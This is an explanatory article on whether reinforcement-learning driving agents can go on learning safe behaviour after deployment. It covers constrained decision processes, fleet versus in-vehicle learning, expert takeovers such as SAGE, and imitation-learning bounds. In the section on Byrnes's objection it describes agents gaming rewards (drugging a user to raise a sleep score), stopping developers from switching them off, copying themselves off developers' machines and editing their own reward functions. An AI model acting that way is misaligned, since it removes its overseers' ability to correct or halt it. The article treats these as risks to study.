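# Can reinforcement-learning agents keep learning safe behaviour after deployment? Demonstrations, rewards and autonomous driving

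## What does it mean for a driving agent to learn safe behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to raise later scores. Such programs have beaten human champions at Go, StarCraft II, car racing and drone racing, and this success has led researchers to try the method on driving (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*).

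Unlike a lost game of Go, a driving error can kill, so developers do most of the trial and error in simulation. Whether a car could safely continue it on public roads is an open question. Some people think it could, if it started with recordings of good human drivers and a sensible scoring formula and learned the rest from experience. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "learning safe behaviour" means, and the phrase is less precise than it seems.

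### A car passes a parked truck

A car is travelling at 50 km/h on a town street. A delivery truck is stopped at the kerb ahead, and a pedestrian may be about to step out from behind it. The car's driving software is the *agent*, a system that observes a situation, acts, and can change its behaviour in response to the outcome. The *state* is everything that matters about the world at that instant, including the pedestrian, if there is one. An *action* is the next command to the brakes, motor and steering. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

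The cameras cannot see through the truck, so they do not capture the whole state. The image is the same whether the pavement behind it is empty or a child is waiting there. Theorists call this a partially observable problem. Even a perfect policy cannot match its speed to the true situation and has to choose one speed that is acceptable for both.

After every step the *reward function* gives the agent a number. Xiaomi's electric-car division published a typical one in *DriveZero* (2026), which describes a driving policy that the company trained in simulation:

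rₜ = hₜ + (1 − dₜ) × (gₜ + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / H)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and hₜ is a penalty for a serious safety event. Such an event ends the simulated drive and sets dₜ to 1; otherwise dₜ is 0. A one-time bonus, gₜ, is given for reaching the goal. The six q's are scores between 0 and 1 for safety, rule compliance and comfort, and H is the length of the drive, 110 steps. Because the six scores are multiplied together, a zero on any one of them makes the product zero for that step.

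The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole drive, and training aims to make it as large as possible. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of the return that follows each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate a little towards what happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose the estimate for passing the truck at 50 km/h is 10, α is 0.1, and this pass ends the drive in a collision with a reward of −1,000. The new estimate is 10 + 0.1 × (−1,000 − 10) = −91, and slowing down now looks better. A run of lucky passes before that collision would not have lowered the estimate.

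*Exploration* means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. The policy in *DriveZero* assigns a probability to every possible command. During training, the software draws commands at random from that distribution, so the simulated car sometimes passes the truck faster or slower than it would under the most probable command. During evaluation, the software executes only the most probable command.

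### The two decision processes

The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write it as six items, (S, A, R, P, ρ₀, γ).

| Symbol | Meaning | At the truck |
|---|---|---|
| S | the set of possible states | every arrangement of car, truck and pedestrian |
| A | the set of possible actions | every braking, accelerating and steering command |
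| R | the reward function | the score for each step |
| P | the probability of each next state, given the present state and action | how likely someone is to step out, how the car responds to the brakes |
| ρ₀ | the probability of each starting state | how often a drive begins with a person behind the truck |
| γ | the discount factor, above 0 and at most 1 | how much a reward ten seconds away counts now |

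The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected return:

V_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E stands for the average over everything that chance decides. That average is where safety can slip away. Say a fast pass earns one extra point for the time it saves, and a collision costs 10,000 points but happens only once in 100,000 fast passes. The fast pass then comes out ahead by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 points, and an agent that maximises return will learn to drive fast. (The numbers are invented, but any finite penalty has a collision rate low enough to produce the same result.)

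A constrained decision process takes the harm out of that bargain. It adds a *cost* c, a number that is never negative and that the designer keeps apart from the reward. The cost might be 1 when the car hits a person and 0 otherwise. It also adds a limit κ:

maximise V_r(π), subject to V_c(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ κ

Under the constraint, an agent can no longer make up for breaking the limit by saving time. Xu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the limit, and the fast pass is tempting in this sense. If a problem had no tempting policies, maximising reward alone would solve it and the constraint would have no effect.

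The most common way to solve a constrained process is to penalise cost with a weight λ, raising the weight during training while the agent exceeds the cost limit and lowering it otherwise. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report that low penalties often leave the policy unsafe, while high ones make it so cautious that it barely does its task.

### Limits on the average and rules without exceptions

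How safe the agent must be now depends on the limit κ. If each collision has a cost of 1 and κ is 0.0001 per drive, a fleet that makes a million drives may hit a hundred people and still satisfy the constraint.

Wagner and colleagues call such a limit a soft constraint and think it suits battery charge or wear, where some cost is acceptable if it stays low on average. For collisions they want a hard constraint, which requires that the probability of cost ever rising above zero be zero. Most research has still used positive limits. In Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, a typical limit is 25.

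The gap between the two kinds of constraint depends on how low the limit is. An inequality in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the probability of at least one unsafe step in a drive can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting the expected number to 0.0001 therefore caps the chance of any violation at one in ten thousand, whereas with a limit of 25, every drive could contain a violation. A limit of exactly zero is a hard constraint, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they (almost) never occur. Wachi and colleagues also describe stricter versions that apply at every moment, with a threshold that may change, as a speed limit does along a route.

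Setting the limit to zero would not work at the parked truck. No policy that drives past at any normal speed can meet the rule "never hit a pedestrian", because someone may step out one metre in front of the bumper. A usable hard rule has to concern something the car controls. One candidate is to approach a blocked view no faster than the car can stop within the stretch of road its sensors can see to be clear. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 5 metres from 20 km/h. An engineer needs a good model of the brakes to check that rule, and the car will often crawl past trucks that hide nobody. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise notes that hard safety requires accurate models and a tolerance for excess caution. It recommends soft penalties during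 training and, in use, a hard filter, often called a shield, that blocks or replaces actions that break a rule.

### Safe during training or safe afterwards

A constraint also needs a period over which it applies. Training produces a series of policies, π₁, π₂, and so on up to the final one. Xu and colleagues use *safe deployment* to mean that only the final policy has to satisfy the constraint, and *safe exploration* to mean that every policy in the series has to satisfy it.

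An agent trained in simulation only needs to be safe once training ends, because its violations during training harm no one. Wagner and colleagues consider only the final policy and assume that simulation, or some other controlled setting, contains any earlier violations. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the harder problem of satisfying the constraints with probability 1 even while the agent is still learning. According to Xu and colleagues, this is hard to do without prior knowledge of the system and its surroundings, so most methods that attempt it use a model of the machine's dynamics, or some other known structure, from control engineering.

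A car that keeps learning in service needs safe exploration. Its training never ends, so there is no final policy to certify, and every policy it learns along the way controls the car in real traffic. Xu and colleagues note that safe exploration has been studied less than safe deployment, and in their survey they assume safe deployment with a limit on average cost unless they state otherwise. A good result under those assumptions is evidence that the car is safe on the day of its release, but little evidence that it will still be safe after a month of learning on its own.

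### From demonstrations to release

Developers usually train a driving agent in two stages, as *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes. The agent first learns by imitation from *demonstrations*, recordings of human driving that run to hundreds of thousands of hours at production scale. The simplest form of imitation is behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each recorded situation and has well-known errors. Developers then fine-tune the agent's policy, either on further selected demonstrations or by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning may score the policy against recorded expert drives, or it may run in a simulator, where the agent's actions affect what happens next. *TerraTransfer* calls simulator training rare for policies that drive from camera images, because every step requires rendering a realistic scene and passing it through a large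 vision network, though newer simulators have begun to reduce this computation. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on an entry in a simulated driving challenge, describes a policy trained first by imitation on recorded data and then by reinforcement learning in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator to make it more robust in unfamiliar states. A commercial developer would then test the policy and release it.

Developers follow this order by habit, but two projects from 2026 show that they can skip the first step. Xiong and colleagues used only self-play to train the part of their system that chooses actions, with copies of one policy driving all the vehicles in a simulator. Training covered more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres in 96 hours. In *DriveZero*, Xiaomi's policy started from random parameters and practised in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Human driving logs supplied the scenes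 and destinations, but the policy never copied a human's actions. Xiaomi has since run a version of it on a small fleet in real traffic. Both projects still needed people to write a reward function.

### What can change after release

People use "learning after deployment" for at least three arrangements, and arguments about the subject go wrong when they slide from one to another.

*In-vehicle learning* changes the policy's parameters on board while the car is in service. For example, a near miss beside a truck on Monday changes how that car passes trucks on Tuesday, but does not affect other cars. United Nations vehicle regulators have discussed this possibility as continuous learning at "Vehicle Identification Number level", rather than fleet level, according to session reports archived by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

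In *fleet retraining*, vehicles in service record data, engineers train and test a new policy outside the car, and the company sends it out as a software update. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) defines a post-deployment update as an offline change to the released network using newly recorded driving, and explicitly excludes learning on the vehicle. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes a method that learns from real fleet data, using moments when a human took over from the driving software. Its developers intend the improved model to reach production cars over the air.

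Regulation favours this arrangement. In 2023, CLEPA and OICA, the trade associations for parts suppliers and carmakers, presented their position on machine learning to a UN working party. Another expert praised it for describing good practice, which is to develop the software, test it, freeze it and then deploy it. In 2022, OICA's expert had backed the working party's view that a new version of AI software needs fresh approval if it affects the vehicle's original approval, according to excerpts in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). On that view, a car that kept learning after deployment would need fresh approval for every update that affected its original approval.

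Fleet learning can run much faster than a cycle of software releases. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had sixteen two-armed robots practise eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. A central program updated one shared policy from the pooled experience, including failures and human corrections, and periodically sent new versions back to the robots. After a few hours, the average success rate reached 95%. This is an impressive example of learning from experience in service, but the reward was only 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, and a failure such as spilling tea is far less dangerous than a car crash.

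In the last arrangement, a *fixed policy with memory*, the parameters stay frozen while the record of recent events that the policy receives as input changes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) writes such a policy as π_θ(a | o, C), the probability of action a given the current observation o and the context C, where θ is the fixed parameters. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that some pretrained agents can solve new tasks through changes in context alone. For example, a car that has just met two children running out between parked vehicles might pass the next truck at 15 km/h because that record is now part of its input, even though its network is unchanged.

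An agent can have a short memory without learning. The policy in *DriveZero* receives the current moment and four earlier snapshots, which cover less than a second and show little more than which way a cyclist is moving. Run and Ding require the context to contain evidence that the agent can use to improve its later decisions. They also warn that this evidence goes out of date. For example, a record of a quiet street becomes misleading once a school opens there. Memory can also last beyond a single drive. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) distinguishes between adapting within the current context, adapting through a file that the machine keeps, and changing the network itself.

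The argument that an agent can keep learning safe behaviour by itself is about in-vehicle learning. According to this argument, the car's own experience, scored by its reward function, will keep moving its policy towards safety without anyone checking each step. Fleet retraining is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because engineers choose the data, test the result and can discard a bad version. A fixed policy with memory is weaker evidence still, because its developers decided before release how it would respond to whatever it remembers.

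## Why might an agent go on learning safe behaviour by itself?

A driving agent might keep learning after deployment in the way people do after passing their test. New drivers have a few frights in their first years and usually improve, although nobody scores each manoeuvre. Unlike a person, an agent can record every near miss exactly.

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent starts safe enough. Demonstrations, or practice in a simulator, have made it good enough to go on the road and learn there.
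2. The reward marks unsafe acts as bad. When the car does something dangerous, its return goes down.
3. Experience contains survivable lessons. Near misses and emergency stops are far more common than serious crashes, and they reveal the same mistakes without hurting anyone.
4. The lessons carry over to new situations. What the agent learns beside one truck also improves how it passes a bus or a hedge.
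5. The lessons are kept. Later learning, say about motorways, does not undo them.

If all five hold, the car gets safer the more it drives, and nobody has to check each change.

In the parked truck example, a pedestrian steps out from behind the truck and the car stops a metre short. The reward function penalises the emergency stop and the small gap, so the car passes the next truck at 35 km/h instead of 50. If the policy has learned something general about blocked views, the car also slows down for hedges and parked buses without an engineer having to anticipate them, and it still does so a year later.

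In this form, the argument doesn't require a perfect reward function, as long as the safer of two actions scores higher in the situations the car actually meets. A frozen policy, the alternative, will make the same mistake at the thousandth truck as at the first. But the argument does require all five premises. If the car has no survivable mistakes to learn from, for example, even an excellent reward function has nothing to score until somebody is hurt.

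Engineers can compensate for a weak premise with outside help. For example, a human ready to take the wheel lets the agent learn from many mistakes it would not otherwise survive. The car may be much safer as a result, but this is poor evidence that the agent could have managed alone. All the driving experiments that people cite in support of the argument include some help of this kind.

### The era of experience

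The best-known case for learning from experience is about AI in general. David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make it in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI has nearly used up the human data that can still improve strong systems, and that imitation alone cannot take an agent far beyond what people already know. They expect the next source of data to be the agent's own activity in the world, because that data improves as the agent does.

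One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof checker. A driving agent would also learn from demonstrations first and experience afterwards, but traffic gives much less reliable feedback than a proof checker. The checker catches every error, whereas an agent that passes a parked truck carelessly will usually do so without incident.

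Silver and Sutton want each agent to have a *stream* of experience that lasts for years. The language models of the time mostly handled short exchanges and carried little over from one to the next. An agent with a stream could follow a user's sleep, activity and diet for months and adjust its advice to long-term trends. It might adapt by changing its network's parameters or by using context alone, so the proposal covers both in-vehicle learning and a fixed policy with memory.

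They also want rewards that are *grounded* in the world. A grounded reward measures what happens after the agent's advice is tried, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam result, or whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty. When an expert scores the advice before anyone has tried it, they call the score human prejudgement, and argue that an agent trained on such scores cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate.

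In driving, a reward based purely on consequences would count a fast pass beside a truck as a success if nobody happened to be behind the truck. A driving instructor would still call the pass dangerous, but that is a prejudgement, not a consequence. Designers can count near misses and short gaps as consequences, but then they have to decide in advance which ones matter.

A single signal rarely captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose to learn the reward function too. A neural network would take in signals from the user and the environment and produce the reward. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Learning then happens on two levels:

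inner level: find the policy π that earns the most total reward under r_φ

outer level: adjust φ so that users are more satisfied with what π does

r_φ is the reward network with parameters φ. The inner level can use a great deal of experience, while the outer level needs only a little human feedback. In a car, passengers who dislike late braking could say so, and the reward network would begin to penalise it.

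Silver and Sutton close the paper by accepting that learning from experience will increase some safety risks. Agents that act by themselves for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they also see safety benefits. A fixed system can become unsuited to a changing world, whereas a learning agent could work around broken hardware, or recognise that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it. A car with worn brakes, for instance, could learn to leave more room to stop.

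They also expect that people can often correct a bad reward function by trial and error before it does great damage, though they add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. This should work for late braking, which passengers will complain about long before it injures anyone. It works less well for a hazard whose first clear sign is a death. They also point out that experience in the physical world takes time, which may slow down AI's improvement of itself. This slowness is a drawback for a single car, which may drive for many years before it meets a particular hazard.

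Kahn (2026) reported in January, in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*, that Silver had since left Google DeepMind to start a lab called Ineffable Intelligence. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

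### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning reinforcement-learning agents with human wishes, agrees in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that powerful future AI will learn in this way, but thinks the safety plan would fail. He begins with the fitness example. An agent rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user. In his view, user feedback does not solve the problem because it only selects among the reward functions that the network can represent. Better selection would not help if every one of those functions leads to dangerous behaviour when a capable agent maximises it.

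Byrnes also explains why reinforcement learning has worked so well despite this. Developers train an agent, and if they dislike what it does, they switch it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. When an agent in a boat-racing game scores points by spinning in circles while on fire, they can add waypoints to the reward so that it follows the course. He expects this loop to keep working for a while, then to fail catastrophically once agents plan well enough to foresee that their developers may switch them off and to stop them from doing so.

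That last step has little bearing on today's driving policies, which choose steering and braking commands and have no obvious way to interfere with their developers. But the loop itself matters a great deal for cars. People look at the behaviour, decide that it is wrong and change the reward. The past successes of reinforcement learning therefore depended on developers as well as agents, and do not show that an agent would have corrected its behaviour by itself.

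Another part of the objection also applies to driving. Many agents judge a plan by a learned estimate of future reward, such as Q, rather than by the reward function itself. The estimate can be badly wrong about something the agent has never tried, and the reward function corrects it only after the agent has acted. Byrnes worries about an agent that copies itself off its developers' computers or edits its own reward function. Similarly, a car could give a high estimate to passing the truck fast because it has not yet met a child there.

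Silver and Sutton offer a partial reply. They write that people set goals for one another all the time and change those goals when they see somebody gaming them. A defender could add that situations do not stay unfamiliar for long to an agent that keeps learning, because each one becomes training data as soon as it has happened. This is a good reply for ordinary driving errors, but it fails for irreversible ones, so its strength depends largely on how many of a car's dangerous errors are preceded by a harmless warning.

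### Keeping a trusted driver in reserve

Researchers who try such learning on cars often keep a *baseline policy*, a trusted driving policy that acts when the learned one seems unreliable. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) paired a learned policy with conventional rule-based driving. The learned policy took over only when the rules seemed to be working poorly and confidence in the learned policy was high. They wanted to benefit reliably from a policy that was not yet well trained.

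Two years later, *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended this to a car that improves with the data it collects while driving. More training data does not always improve a learned driving policy, so the method uses a worst-case measure of confidence in the policy. With this measure, further training should improve the car's performance or leave it unchanged. Cao, Jiang and colleagues evaluated the method in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they also demonstrated at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. At every stage the system matched or outperformed the default policy.

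The guarantee applies to the learned and default policies combined. Early on, when the learned policy is based on little data, nearly all the safety comes from the default. The learned policy contributes more later, but the combination is only guaranteed to do no worse than the default, so it may still be unsafe if the default is.

### Testing each update before it drives

Another safeguard is to examine every new version of the policy before it takes the wheel. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, have the current policy drive and record its trips. A third of the recordings go into training a candidate policy, and the rest serve as a test. The candidate does not drive during the test. Instead, the software reweights each recorded trip by how much more or less likely the candidate would have been to choose the same actions:

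weight of a trip = the product, over all its steps, of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Suppose the old policy brakes early for half of all parked trucks, and its return averages 0.6 when it does and −0.2 when it does not, which makes 0.2 overall. A candidate brakes early 80% of the time. Its early-braking trips get a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and the others 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the weighted average comes to 0.44. The candidate looks better, and it has not yet passed a single truck. (These numbers are invented.)

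An estimate from a limited set of recordings can be wrong, so the software resamples them 2,000 times to find a lower bound that the candidate's true average should exceed with 90% confidence. It adopts the candidate only if this lower bound is above the old policy's estimated average. Otherwise the old policy keeps driving and collecting data. When the team compared confidence levels of 70%, 80% and 90%, the strictest level, 90%, produced the fewest updates and the steadiest improvement.

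This rule is sensible, and a company could also use it in fleet retraining. But the confidence applies to only one update at a time. If ten candidates no better than the old policy were each tested at exactly 90% confidence, there would be a 65% chance that at least one passed. The test also measures return, and recordings without a serious crash can hardly show that the new policy crashes slightly more often.

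All the driving was on simulated freeways. In one emergency a truck cuts in from 15 metres ahead, and in another a car 10 metres ahead brakes hard. The finished policy of Hu, Yan and colleagues avoided a collision in all 100 runs of each. An ordinary learned policy avoided one in 80 of the truck runs and all 100 of the braking runs, while the rule-based planner did so in 27 of the truck runs and none of the braking runs. That is a poor record for a planner that also served as the safety checker in everyday cruising, where it drove until the learned policy's return exceeded its own.

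In these emergencies, then, the agent did acquire the skill by learning, and it learned by crashing. The early policy hit the truck. After about 18,000 simulation steps a later version got round it, and after nearly 200,000 it did so smoothly. However, the learned policy incurred a larger penalty than the rules for driving close to other vehicles. Results for everyday cruising were more mixed. The learned policy's success rate was 10 percentage points higher than that of the rules and it drove about 31% faster, but it also changed lanes three and a half times as often. A rising return can reflect speed as well as safety.

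### Learning from takeovers

Real mistakes are scarcer than simulated ones, and a recording of a mistake does not show its cause. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,843 occasions on which a driver took over from an automated car during road tests in Chinese cities, including Beijing and Guangzhou. The driving policy was at fault in some cases, but in others the driver intervened casually or the sensors had missed an obstacle. Retraining the policy on cases where it was not at fault could make it worse.

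Their software works backwards from each takeover to the first moment when another road user did something the agent had hardly ever seen. For each nearby pedestrian and vehicle, it uses the agent's past experience to generate 1,000 predictions of its position one second later. If the actual position had a probability below 0.01%, the software treats that movement as the reason for the takeover. If it finds no such movement, it discards the case. Otherwise it rebuilds the scene in a simulator, varies how the other road user reacts to the car, and trains the policy there.

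Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of danger, with 100 reconstructed cases of each: a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road, and an overtaking vehicle cutting in. They used at most five cases of each kind for training. A policy trained on plain replays of the recordings collided in 45% of the crossings and 42% of the cut-ins, while the policy trained with the reasons collided in 0% and 6%. The latter policy still got stuck in 18% of the crossings. When the software picked the starting moment of the reason at random, the policy got stuck in 39% of them, which suggests that an agent can easily learn the wrong lesson from a takeover and become overcautious.

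This is good evidence that a handful of lessons can carry over to similar situations, but much weaker evidence that an agent can find the lessons alone. A human driver noticed each danger and kept it from becoming a crash, and a driverless car has no one to do that. Timing is also a problem because the real mistake came before the driver took over, so training scenes that began at the moment of takeover hardly improved the policy.

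### SAGE and the decision to hand over control

The most ambitious of these systems is SAGE, short for self-aware guided exploration, which Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, presented in August. The car itself decides when its policy has become unreliable and hands control to an expert, which may be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. It then learns from what the expert did. (There is also theory behind this idea, including proofs that an agent able to ask for help can avoid catastrophe under certain assumptions.)

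The system computes two numbers, which the team named after emotions. Both depend on a world model, a group of neural networks that predict what will follow from a proposed action. "Fear" combines predicted danger with uncertainty:

F = β × ĉ + (1 − β) × σ̂

Here ĉ is the predicted probability of a safety violation (such as a collision), σ̂ is the uncertainty of the predictions, and β sets the balance between them. The world model also predicts several steps ahead to detect dangers that take a moment to develop.

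"Curiosity" is the distance between the next state that the world model predicted and the one that followed. In other reinforcement-learning systems, curiosity is usually a bonus for trying new things. In SAGE it makes the car more cautious, by lowering the threshold for a takeover:

τ = τ_max − ρ(C) × (τ_max − τ_min)

The term ρ(C) is curiosity C, rescaled using a running average of its recent values. When fear F exceeds the threshold τ, the expert takes over and keeps control for a short time, so that control does not switch rapidly between the two. Suppose τ_max is 0.6, τ_min is 0.2 and fear beside a truck is 0.35. The agent goes on driving on a familiar street where ρ(C) is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.56, but the expert takes over on a strange street where ρ(C) is 0.8 and the threshold drops to 0.28.

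All this depends on the world model's uncertainty estimate rising in unfamiliar situations. SAGE computes σ̂ as the average of the spreads that the individual networks predict. Disagreement between the networks would indicate unfamiliarity more directly, because each network can be wrong about an unfamiliar hazard and still predict a narrow spread. Hu, Huang and colleagues warn that the fear signal may be miscalibrated in highly atypical scenes or when sensors fail, so that help comes late.

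Learning then combines reinforcement with imitation. The reinforcement part trains the agent to get a high return while keeping its average fear near a set target. It does this by raising or lowering a penalty weight, as in a constrained decision process. A safety violation also brings a penalty large enough that a drive ending in one should always score below a safe drive. The agent should therefore prefer no crash to a certain crash, but as with any finite penalty, a small risk of crashing can still be worth taking.

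The imitation part pulls the policy towards the expert's action at each step of a takeover, with a weight of

ω = exp(Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, agent's action))

The weight is about 2.7 if the estimate for the expert's action is one point higher than the other action's, and about 0.37 if it is one point lower, so the agent can disregard clumsy help. But Q is the agent's own estimate, and help is most valuable where that estimate is wrong. For example, an agent that overrates fast passes will give little weight to an expert who slows down.

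### What the expert contributed

For their main driving test, Hu, Huang and colleagues took 500 short traffic scenes from recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo, trained on 400 and tested on the other 100. Each scene also had an adversarial version, in which the surrounding vehicles behave more dangerously, for example by cutting in suddenly.

| Policy | Collisions, normal traffic | Collisions, adversarial traffic | Successful drives, adversarial traffic |
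|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent (SAC) | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| Earlier agent with a fear signal (FNI-RL) | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% |

SAGE had 70% fewer collisions than the standard agent in adversarial traffic, and its average speed was only about 5% lower. It still collided in more than one scene out of eight, which would be intolerable in a real car, though the team designed these scenes to be dangerous.

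It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the agent itself. During SAGE's training, a separate, already trained expert policy took over at dangerous moments. The other agents in the table had no such help, and the comparison omits the expert's own collision rate. SAGE did learn something lasting from the takeovers, since its policy later handled several of the same scenes without the expert.

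A test with a change of route shows this dependence more clearly. The agent practised on one long route for 1,000 drives, then switched to another for 500, with different road geometry and with buses, fire engines and ambulances added to the traffic. After the switch, the standard agent succeeded less often and collided more, while SAGE's performance fell less and recovered sooner. Fear and takeovers rose at first and then declined, as intended. But the expert on the new route was a policy that the team had already trained there, and a car driving on a road for the first time would have no such expert unless a person were on call.

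Tests with a small wheeled robot show more of what the agent itself can add. The robot reached its goal in all 20 runs of each of four indoor tasks, compared with 16 to 20 runs per task for HG-DAgger, a method that learns from an expert's interventions purely by imitation. In one task an obstacle kept moving across the robot's path, and the expert typically responded by stopping abruptly. Over nine rounds of practice, the robot learned to pass behind the obstacle instead. This improved on the expert's response, but the robot was moving at less than half a metre per second, so it could experiment with little risk.

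Hu, Huang and colleagues also simulated a pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked truck. The expert in this case had learned from human driving and human corrections, and with its help SAGE's driving became steadily safer. The comparison agent had no expert, only a reward function that gave −10 for a collision and 5 for reaching the goal. It met the same hazard repeatedly and was still hitting the pedestrian late in training. A stronger algorithm might have coped, and learning without an expert did succeed in the freeway emergencies studied by Hu, Yan and colleagues. But in those emergencies the truck that cut in and the car that braked were visible, whereas an agent passing a parked truck has to learn to slow down while the road still looks empty.

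## How far do expert demonstrations carry a driving agent?

The agent that kept hitting the pedestrian behind the truck had never seen a driver slow down there. A recording of a careful driver would have shown it how, and an agent that copies such drivers starts with a habit it could otherwise learn only through accidents. The argument's first premise is that the agent starts out safe enough to learn in traffic, and whether that holds depends largely on how well such copying works.

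Behavioural cloning treats driving as a prediction problem. Every moment of a recording gives a pair, the situation s and the expert's action a, and training adjusts the policy to make the expert's actions as probable as possible:

minimise the average of −log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs

If the policy gives a probability of 0.9 to the braking command the expert chose, the loss for that moment is 0.11, compared with 2.3 at a probability of 0.1. The method needs no reward function or exploration, and training puts nobody in danger.

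### One slip leads to another

Unlike a spam filter, a driving policy affects what it sees next. If it steers slightly too close to the kerb, the car ends up in a position the expert was never in. The recordings don't show what to do there, so a second error becomes more likely. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that these compounding errors can make the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grow with the square of the drive's length.

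The reasoning is short. Let a drive have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Until its first slip, the car is exactly where the expert would have been, so the chance of a slip somewhere in the drive is at most Tε. After a slip, suppose the worst, which is that every remaining step goes wrong, at a total cost of up to T. Multiplying the two gives

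J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a drive. Take an error rate of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second. The extra cost can then reach 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100, and a drive twice as long raises that to 400.

This is a worst case, though some problems reach it. It allows the errors to cluster at the start of the drive, where they spoil the most steps. If errors were equally likely at every step and the car never recovered from one, the extra cost would be about 48.

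### Letting the expert correct the learner

A driving instructor doesn't only demonstrate. The instructor also watches the pupil drift towards the kerb and explains what to do from there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's own drives.
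2. Let that policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

The bound for a policy that does well in its own situations comes from imagining a relay, in which the learner drives first and the expert takes over for the rest. Compare a handover after 200 steps with a handover after 201. The two drives can differ only if the learner chooses a different action from the expert at step 201, which has an average probability of ε. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert drives from then on. Delaying the handover by one step therefore adds at most uε on average, and it takes T such delays to get from an all-expert drive to an all-learner drive:

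J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

With the same error rate and length, and u equal to 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1 instead of 100.

The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because ε now refers to the situations the learner gets into, which may be harder than the expert's. The value of u matters more, and it makes the better guarantee strongest for the errors that are least important to safety. When the expert could correct a mistake within a few steps, as with a car that has drifted 20 centimetres, u is small. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, such as passing the truck at 50 km/h as a child steps out, u can be as large as 1,000, and the bound is back at 100.

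Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so that a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and the policy learned nothing from them about recovering. With DAgger, which used one lap of training data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

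Collecting the same data with a real car would be riskier, because a half-trained policy would have to drive in traffic, whereas a kart that falls off the track reappears in the middle of it. One way to limit this risk is to have the expert take over before a mistake has had its full effect, as in SAGE.

### Does the length of the drive matter?

Later theory has made cloning look better in some conditions and worse in others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, with the logarithmic loss given above, the performance gap between the cloned agent and the expert can grow only in proportion to the drive's length, the same rate DAgger offered.

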